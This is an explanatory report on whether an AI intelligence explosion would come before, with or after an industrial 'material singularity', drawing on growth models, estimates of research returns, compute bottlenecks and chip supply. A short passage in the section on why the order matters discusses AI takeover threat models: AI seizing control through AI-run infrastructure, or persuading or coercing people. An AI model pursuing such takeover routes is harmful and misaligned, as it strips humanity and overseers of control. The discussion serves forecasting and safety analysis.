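# Whether an intelligence explosion would come before, with or after a material singularity

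## What are an intelligence explosion and a material singularity?

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens when AI systems do the research that improves AI, and years of advances arrive within months or less. A material singularity would be a comparable acceleration in the physical world. Automated factories would build more factories, power plants and robots, and physical output would multiply within years. People who take both ideas seriously disagree about which would come first, how closely the other would follow, and whether either could happen alone. Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly a chip factory can be built, and a fair amount is about what the terms mean.

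### Good's argument and its modern form

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

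*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of the argument, spells out the step that Good took quickly. If people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and so on, provided that each machine does what it is capable of. Chalmers calls whatever might stop a machine from doing so a "defeater", and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Even without defeaters, the argument shows only that intelligence would increase, not how fast. The next design might take a week or a decade, and it might need a new generation of computer chips.

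The present-day definition is weaker than Good's. It requires only that AI systems take over AI research, not that they outdo people at everything. A *software intelligence explosion* is the special case in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and methods, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Researchers call these chips, and the computation they supply, *compute*. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) similarly distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers of fixed efficiency. An outward explosion is already partly industrial, because people or machines have to mine and process the matter.

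### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, defines an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, as a rapid increase in physical capabilities through a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They have in mind an array of machines, most of them probably not humanoid, that make parts for other machines and can together reproduce the whole array, so no single robot has to copy itself.

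Factories have made machines for two centuries without setting off a material singularity, because the machines needed workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that workers have always complemented machines, so machines beyond the number that people can operate add little. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, likewise argues that labour is the limit because nobody can manufacture new workers. A robot that does a worker's job removes this limit, because a factory can produce it like any other machine.

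*AGI* (artificial general intelligence) means, in Binder's usage, AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. (MacAskill and Moorhouse use a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) *Full automation* means that machines do every task that production requires, cognitive and physical. Binder thinks AGI leads to full automation fairly directly, because a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot. But the two are different conditions, and the question of order is largely about the time between them.

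### What "singularity" means

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam wrote in 1958 that they had talked about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in the 1980s. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense (Good's intelligence explosion).

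"Material singularity" has no settled definition. Davidson and Hadshar, Binder, and MacAskill and Moorhouse all use the term "industrial explosion" instead. In this report, *industrial explosion* means the feedback process and *material singularity* means its outcome, a world in which physical output and infrastructure have multiplied within years. This use of "singularity" is loose and does not imply infinite growth.

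A numerical example shows how growth that is singular in the strict sense differs from growth that is only fast. Suppose an industry starts with one factory. With linear growth, it adds one factory a year. With exponential growth, the number of factories doubles every year. With singular growth, shown in the last column of the table, the number also doubles in the first year, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

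| After | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 years | 6 | 32 | about 96 |
| 9 years | 10 | 512 | about 3.8 million |
| 10 years | 11 | 1,024 | no finite number |

The last entry is a true mathematical singularity. The doublings take 1, 0.9, 0.81 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into exactly ten years. An argument about computers that Chalmers takes from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky has the same structure. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Exponential growth, however short its *doubling time* (0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate, so one year at a rate of 0.69), gives a finite number at every date.

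Economists express the difference through returns to scale. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model that it credits to Aghion and colleagues. A simple version is dA/dt = cA^φ, where A is the capability of a machine, c is a constant and φ measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If φ is below 1, each further gain is harder to make than the last and the growth rate decays toward zero. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek add a case between the last two, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. They call this a Type I growth explosion, and infinite output in finite time a Type II.

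Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics, or just a finite supply of energy, rule out the infinite case in reality. A curve of this kind can still describe growth before some limit takes hold. Hutter adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the world would be vastly different even if progress stopped on reaching them.

Forecasts of an industrial explosion describe two kinds of growth. Binder's central calculation holds technology fixed and has output growing exponentially at a high constant rate, doubling roughly every year. Forethought expects growth to accelerate, because better technology makes robots easier to build, and if robots become twice as easy to build, the growth rate doubles. Both kinds of growth are explosions by any ordinary standard, but only the accelerating kind has even the form of a singularity.

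### Why count machines and not money

Explosive growth is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of everything an economy produces. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, a sceptical commentary, cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's threshold of 30% annual growth in world GDP, roughly ten times the historical rate. At that rate, GDP would double in just over two and a half years.

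GDP is a poor measure of an industrial explosion because adding up steel, haircuts and robots requires prices, which the explosion would drastically change. Goods that machines make using other machines would become extremely cheap, so a thousandfold increase in their number might add far less than a thousandfold to their measured value. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that enormous productivity gains shrank American agriculture to less than 1% of GDP, because people did not want proportionately more food as it got cheaper. Agriculture's share of GDP is therefore a poor measure of how much food it produces. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that new products have no earlier price to compare with. They think stock prices are no more reliable than GDP, because AGI could raise both expected profits and the interest rates that investors use to discount them.

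Binder therefore measures output in physical quantities, such as tonnes of metal, kilowatt-hours of electricity and numbers of machines, and the discussion here does the same. He argues that these quantities are also more relevant, since military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its dollar price.

Physical output is also hard to measure as a single quantity, because tonnes of copper and robot arms can't be added together without prices to weight them. If every industry grows at the same rate, prices aren't needed, because the output of every good doubles in the same time. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses this case to compute what he calls the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can expand if it reinvests all its output. But when industries grow at different rates,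 with robots multiplying quickly and power stations slowly, "output doubled" means little unless one knows which output.

### The possible orders

Forethought argues that the industrial explosion would start after the intelligence explosion and initially run more slowly. This is partly because physical tasks are harder to automate and partly because its *generation time*, the time one turn of a feedback loop takes, is longer. For example, building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

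Physical growth could come first only if AI were good enough to run machinery but its own improvement stayed slow, because of a shortage of either ideas or chips. Binder does not predict this, but he still finds an industrial explosion when he assumes no self-improvement to superintelligence and no new technology. If he is right, rapid physical growth requires AI at about the human level, but not superhuman AI.

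The two might also arrive together. If better AI requires ever more chips and electricity, and automated factories supply both, then the research loop and the factory loop are a single loop, and neither half clearly leads.

Either explosion could happen without the other. A software intelligence explosion could take place in existing data centres while laws, a shortage of capable robots or construction times kept the physical economy growing at close to its old pace. The reverse case dates back at least to Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and foresees "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" without it. Possibly neither explosion will happen, and the AEI commentary leans towards expecting no explosion in economic growth.

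Anyone making a claim about order also needs to specify whether it concerns the start of a process or its effect on the world. Exponential growth from a small base is hard to notice for a long time. If self-copying factories begin as 1% of industry and double every year while the rest stands still, they need between six and seven years to equal the rest. An intelligence explosion that began three years after them could transform science, software and warfare before most people had seen one of the factories. Alternatively, AI research might accelerate first but have effects only inside a few laboratories, while robots that came later changed every town.

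The start of the industrial explosion is hard to date. In Forethought's account, AI first raises the output of existing factories by directing human workers through phones or wearable sensors. This stage requires only cognitive advances and might come quickly. But it is a one-time gain rather than a feedback loop, because the number of human workers still limits output. By the definition used here, the industrial explosion begins when machines can build more machines without that limit.

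Paul Christiano, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, calls an AI takeoff "slow" if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This well-known test is based only on effects, so it doesn't require start dates. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

### Why the order matters

In a self-described rough note, Forethought gives four reasons to care how fast an industrial explosion would be. Each also bears on the order of the intelligence explosion and the material singularity.

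Some technologies depend on experiments that need large physical facilities. If the intelligence explosion comes long before the industrial explosion, progress on these technologies may be delayed until the industrial explosion, while mathematics and software advance quickly.

A second concern is the balance of power between states. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production. In general, a lead multiplies output by 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). If output doubles every 25 years, roughly as it has in rich countries, a two-year lead means only about 6% more production. This rule assumes that both sides grow equally fast, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments could reinvest a larger share of output and so overtake countries that started ahead. A country that leads in AI but not in factories would hold a decisive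 advantage only if it could use its AI to build up industry before its rivals caught up.

The order also affects the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Many of the routes to takeover that Forethought has in mind involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. If superhuman AI arrived years before capable robots, it would depend on people during those years to run power stations and repair data centres. It would depend on people much less from the outset if automated industry were already in place. However, an AI system that could persuade or coerce people might not need its own robots.

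An industrial explosion would also feed back into AI by rapidly increasing the supply of energy and compute. An intelligence explosion that had stalled for lack of chips could resume once factories had made more. Whether and how soon it would stall depends on how much software improvements alone can advance AI on existing chips.

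## Could AI improve explosively without new hardware?

If better software is enough for AI to improve explosively, the intelligence explosion would very likely come first, because AI could go through years of progress while factories, mines and power stations stayed roughly as they are. If AI also needs many more chips, its progress has to wait until they are built. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. The paper has 22 authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research and development (R&D).

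### The software feedback loop

AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, which then finds better algorithms, data and training methods. These let a laboratory build AI that does the same work with less compute, or better work with the same compute. The existing chips can then run a larger or more capable AI workforce, which finds further improvements.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten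 in either direction, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. This assumes that AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's systems.

Even a workforce of that size might not keep accelerating, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A standard model from the economics of innovation weighs the two effects against each other. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be the total research effort. Then

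dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ is the gain from more research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery, and if λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the equation gives

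growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β is the *returns to research effort*. This is the earlier growth model, dA/dt = cA^φ, with φ = 1 + λ − β, so the doublings speed up if r is above 1, keep a steady pace if it is exactly 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The table shows the difference for λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Time taken by | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.33 |
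|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 9 months | 4.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 9th doubling | 18 months | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| All nine | 89 months | 41 months | 22 months |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. The variable A measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and leaves out how intelligent each AI is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers would presumably work on making AI more intelligent as well as more efficient.

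### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses historical data on three subfields of AI research. The method essentially compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the workforce, which Ho and Whitfill measured by counting the researchers who published papers. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21). Two of them extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with a loop that fades out.

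Chan and colleagues use these values to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after AI research is fully automated. They average the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training. The pace reaches ten times today's after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers.

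It also assumes that only diminishing returns slow research, and that r stays at its historical level while software becomes more than 350 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because efficiency has physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far off these limits are.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to accept. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the frictions. In the usual version of the model, as Ord gives it, λ can't exceed 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, λ − β falls to 0.28. By the same arithmetic, the tenfold speed-up would then be nearly two years away and would require software to become almost 4,000 times as efficient. That would still be a dramatic acceleration, but it depends on software having much more room for improvement.

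The historical data probably bias r upward in one respect, because compute grew rapidly over the same years and some software improvements pay off only with a lot of it. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when training uses a lot of compute. With the stock of chips fixed, r could therefore be lower than its historical value. Chan and colleagues also give reasons it could be higher. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training (further training after the main run) and from better tools. The model also treats many mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one, so it may undervalue AI that is more capable rather than just cheaper.

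Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, with r between 1 and 4. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 from the history of computer chess.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 27 October 2026) gives the newest estimate of r, which is barely above 1. It mainly uses the cost of running trained models, because that cost determines how many automated researchers a laboratory can have. At a fixed level of performance, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year (a continuous growth rate of 0.92), while laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Published measurements of the efficiency trend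 disagree by a factor of ten, so the second decimal place of r is not meaningful.

### Tasks that resist automation

All these estimates of r describe a loop in which AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they can slow the rest. Tadepalli objects that the simple model implies enough first-year computer science students could always do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and separates progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can perform, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform.

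In this model, an unlimited supply of AI labour can multiply the output of human researchers by at most 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), where α is the automated share of tasks and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, automating half of the tasks allows at most about a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows about 370-fold, so the limit depends heavily on the last few tasks left to humans. But automating more tasks isn't enough by itself to cause an explosion, because it spreads the same compute more thinly. Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough.

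To estimate the trend in capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. On this basis the return for capability is 3.45, where anything above 1 is sufficient. The calculation assumes that only length makes a task hard and that METR's 96 timed tasks are representative of AI research. But choosing what to investigate next might stay difficult for AI however long its time horizon becomes.

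Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The draws reflect only the spread of the published evidence, so Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, and knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and call the likely result "growth spurts". Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a laboratory's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double.

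### Do experiments need more chips?

The simple model also leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. An automated researcher that can't run experiments may contribute little. Whether AI could improve explosively without new hardware then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for example through better experimental design or a better choice of what to test.

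Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, laboratories should have shifted much of their spending towards it. If they need the two in fixed proportions, the mix should hardly have changed. Whitfill and Wu were trying to estimate the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to researchers rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is below 1, they are complements, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

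They got both answers from the same data. Using raw compute, they found an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and compute could easily substitute for each other. They then counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. These models had grown so much that the price of each such experiment had risen faster than wages. Yet laboratories had still shifted spending from staff to experiments, which makes sense only if staff couldn't replace experiments. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

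So the result depends on whether experiments have to grow with frontier models (the most advanced at any time). If small tests reliably show what will work in a large model, raw compute is the right measure, and an explosion on existing chips remains possible. If only near-frontier tests are informative, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of them even as algorithms improve, because better algorithms make experiments and training more efficient by the same factor. Adding automated researchers doesn't raise that number either.

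The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always one third of training compute. This assumption keeps the possible number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second result in particular could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which is nearly the reverse. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did. On the other hand, taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were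 the right measure.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and that AI might learn to do this better. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a laboratory that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. For an explosion, the ability to learn from smaller experiments would have to keep improving, because a one-time gain raises the number of experiments only once.

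An elasticity of exactly 1 falls between the two results. Compute still matters in this case but doesn't block progress, and the gain from extra researchers is multiplied by labour's share of the inputs. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns roughly threefold. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

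A shortage of compute needn't prevent a large temporary speed-up, however. In an example from Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, researchers and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. This limit rules out unlimited growth, but 30 years of progress in one year would be an intelligence explosion by the usual definition.

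### Training time and data

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of efficiency takes less than three months and the ninth takes about two weeks. To progress that fast, laboratories would have to improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, or use more efficient methods to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but have no direct evidence of how far either could go.

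Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models already learn in another way, by generating their own attempts and finding out which succeed. This method suits AI research because an automated researcher can change a program, run it and measure the result. In biology, feedback comes from slower and more expensive experiments.

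Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. In their model, the narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones. AI might then far exceed humans at mathematics and programming but still be mediocre at running a factory. Such a software explosion would come before the material singularity but do little to start it.

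### How much of AI research is automated in late 2026?

The laboratories report the highest figures. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic estimates that AI did about 1% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision early in 2026, and 26% in August. It sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. OpenAI reports that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google reports the same for almost all work that involves writing code. Those statements show how widely staff use AI, but not how much it speeds up research.

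Measures of productivity show smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that puts the gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model at roughly fourfold. Both estimates rely on self-reports. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI still fails at some research tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, can't solve some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

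Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI's present contribution to research is too small to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and that doubling efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. The acceleration therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%. Productivity reports since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs largely by themselves) imply about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50%.

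The gap may be closing. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the 9% figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than staff numbers, and efficiency isn't speeding up to match, the returns to that effort are lower than the calculation assumes. Outsiders can't check this because laboratories don't publish how they divide their R&D spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

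## What if AI progress needs more chips?

Once software gains on a fixed stock of chips run out, further AI progress needs better chips or more of them, which ties the intelligence explosion to the industrial explosion. The order then depends on when software progress stalls. If it stalls before AI can do the work of human engineers, people will have to build the next round of chips at about today's pace. If it stalls later, the software explosion will have come first, leaving a large AI workforce that can help expand chip production.

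### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could increase its own computing power. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. An intelligence explosion that uses all three loops is called "full-stack".

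The gains from the three loops multiply. AI can do 120 times as much work if software becomes ten times as efficient, each chip does four times as much computation, and there are three times as many chips. When one loop reaches its limit, the others can therefore continue, but the slower loops that remain then determine how fast AI progresses.

| Loop | Time for one turn | What eventually stops it |
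|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to months | The best possible use of a given chip |
| Chip technology | Months to decades | The best possible chip |
| Chip production | Years | Energy and materials |

The ranges are wide because the tasks within a loop can differ greatly. Ord estimates that redesigning a scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools and instructions, takes seconds, and that designing a better pretraining process (the main training run) takes months. Times for chip technology vary even more. A factory can start making a new chip design on its existing equipment within months, but better manufacturing equipment often requires new factories. Ord estimates that a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, would take decades, while chip production takes years.

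Nobody knows how far each loop could go. Ord points out that even an optimal neural network might be far less capable than the best algorithm for the same compute, and an optimal silicon chip might be far below the physical limits of computation. An explosion could therefore stop at the limits of the current technology and resume only if someone found a different one. Making more chips doesn't require such a discovery, but it is slow. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software doubles in efficiency nine times in about 17 months. If the number of chips doubled every year, which would be extremely fast for a manufacturing industry, nine doublings would take nine years.

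In a full-stack explosion, AI labour might go into enlarging the whole economy, not just automating chipmaking. More chips need at least more electricity, and chip factories buy chemicals, machines and buildings from much of the rest of industry. But automating chipmaking would probably account for most of the speed-up in AI.

### The time one turn takes

Real feedback loops move in steps. A laboratory has to finish training a model before the model can help to build its successor, and a chip factory produces nothing until its equipment is in place. Models of explosive growth usually treat improvement as continuous instead, so that each gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord's central result is that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time, the length of one step, falls towards zero fast enough.

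In a series like Solomonoff's, each turn of a loop doubles output and the turns take 4, 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, so infinitely many fit into eight years. If no turn can take less than six months, the first four turns are unchanged, but after that output keeps doubling every six months.

| Turns completed | Output | Time taken, no minimum | Time taken, six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |
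| 5 | 32 | 7.75 years | 8 years |
| 6 | 64 | 7.88 years | 8.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.99 years | 10.5 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8 years less 4 minutes | 15.5 years |

For more than seven years, an observer couldn't tell the two cases apart. Without a minimum turn time, the tenth turn would have to take less than three days and the twentieth about four minutes, which is absurd for a factory and hard to imagine for a training run.

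Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability keeps rising without levelling off. Generation times can approach zero and still have an infinite total. If the first generation takes four years, the second two years, the third 16 months and the nth 4/n years, then 100 generations take about 21 years and 10,000 take about 39, and the total has no upper limit. The gain from each generation matters surprisingly little, since a fixed gain every time is enough if the generations get shorter fast enough.

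This is why we need to distinguish generation time from doubling time. A loop could always take six months but multiply capability by 2 on the first turn, by 4 on the second and by 16 on the third. Its average doubling time would fall from six months to three and then to six weeks. Capability would grow much faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date, because only finitely many turns would have happened by then.

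Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold, with the underlying model unchanged, would probably soon run out of improvements. In the scenario he finds plausible, growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes a fast exponential, then levels off as capability nears some ceiling.

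This matters little in practice for training runs. If the shortest useful run took a month and each run doubled capability, capability would still rise about 4,000-fold in a year. But research may also have minimum times. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that researchers can't do all their work in parallel. If one experiment depends on the result of another, it has to wait for that result, even with a million extra researchers.

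For factories, the minimum generation time is much longer, and no amount of intelligence is likely to bring it down to minutes. But the number of factories can still double quickly if it grows enough in each generation. If building and equipping a new generation takes two years, and the number of factories grows eightfold in that time, it has doubled every eight months on average. Supply still can't respond quickly, because a decision to expand has no effect on it until the new factories open.

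### Automating software and hardware research together

The feedback loops could together produce explosive growth even if none would alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Better chips let laboratories run more automated researchers, who improve both software and chips. In a separate economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

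A much simpler calculation with only two sectors shows how this can happen when automation is incomplete in both. Let f be the share of a sector's research that AI does, and r the returns to research effort in that sector. If the amount of AI labour rises by 1%, total research effort in the sector rises by about f%, and that raises the level of its technology by about f × r% before progress falls back to its old pace. The amount of AI labour that a given budget buys is the product of software efficiency and hardware efficiency, so the two percentages add. The loop sustains and accelerates itself if

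f(software) × r(software) + f(hardware) × r(hardware) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that AI does 60% of software research, with returns of 0.8, and 20% of hardware research, with returns of 4. Multiplying each share by its returns gives 0.48 for software and 0.80 for hardware. Both are below 1, so neither sector would explode alone, but they sum to 1.28, so together they would.

By the same arithmetic, automating a little hardware research could matter a lot. At the computer chess estimate of r = 0.83, even a fully automated software loop would fade out on its own. If AI also did 5% of hardware research, the combined loop would explode as long as the returns in hardware were above 3.4. That threshold would be lower if we counted the extra research that a growing economy could fund.

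The simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, gives a similar result. With software research fully automated and the other sectors 5% automated, it reaches a singularity within six years. This example includes one fully automated sector, but their general condition concerns the total strength of the feedback and doesn't require full automation in any sector.

The two-sector calculation leaves out the bottlenecks that arise when some tasks are hard to automate. Davidson and colleagues find that these bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

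The other difficulty is that improvements take effect at once in this model, which Ord discusses as an example of those built on continuous equations. But a better chip has no effect until a factory makes it. If each generation of chip factories took two years, six years would be enough for only three. This delay matters little early on, when the modelled growth is slow, and most near the end, when improvements in the model follow each other within weeks. The six-year figure is therefore better evidence that growth could accelerate strongly than that it would do so in six years.

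### How chip supply grows

Chip factories, called fabs, build up circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. To make the most advanced chips, they need EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other fabs make the memory that AI chips need, and further plants join the memory and processor in one package. A shortage at any stage limits the supply of finished AI chips. If processor output doubles but memory output grows by only a third, that supply also grows by about a third, unless designers use less memory per chip.

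The quickest way to increase chip supply is to get more from existing plants. AI could raise the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) or reduce machines' idle time. Manufacturers could also shift some capacity from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. These are one-time gains. For example, a plant with a 60% yield can increase its output by at most two thirds by raising its yield.

After that, growth requires new fabs and new machines to fill them. A forum post, *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, puts production at about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. These are rough, undated figures, not company data. For the stock of machines to double every year, yearly production would also have to double, rising from 65 to more than 1,000 in four years.

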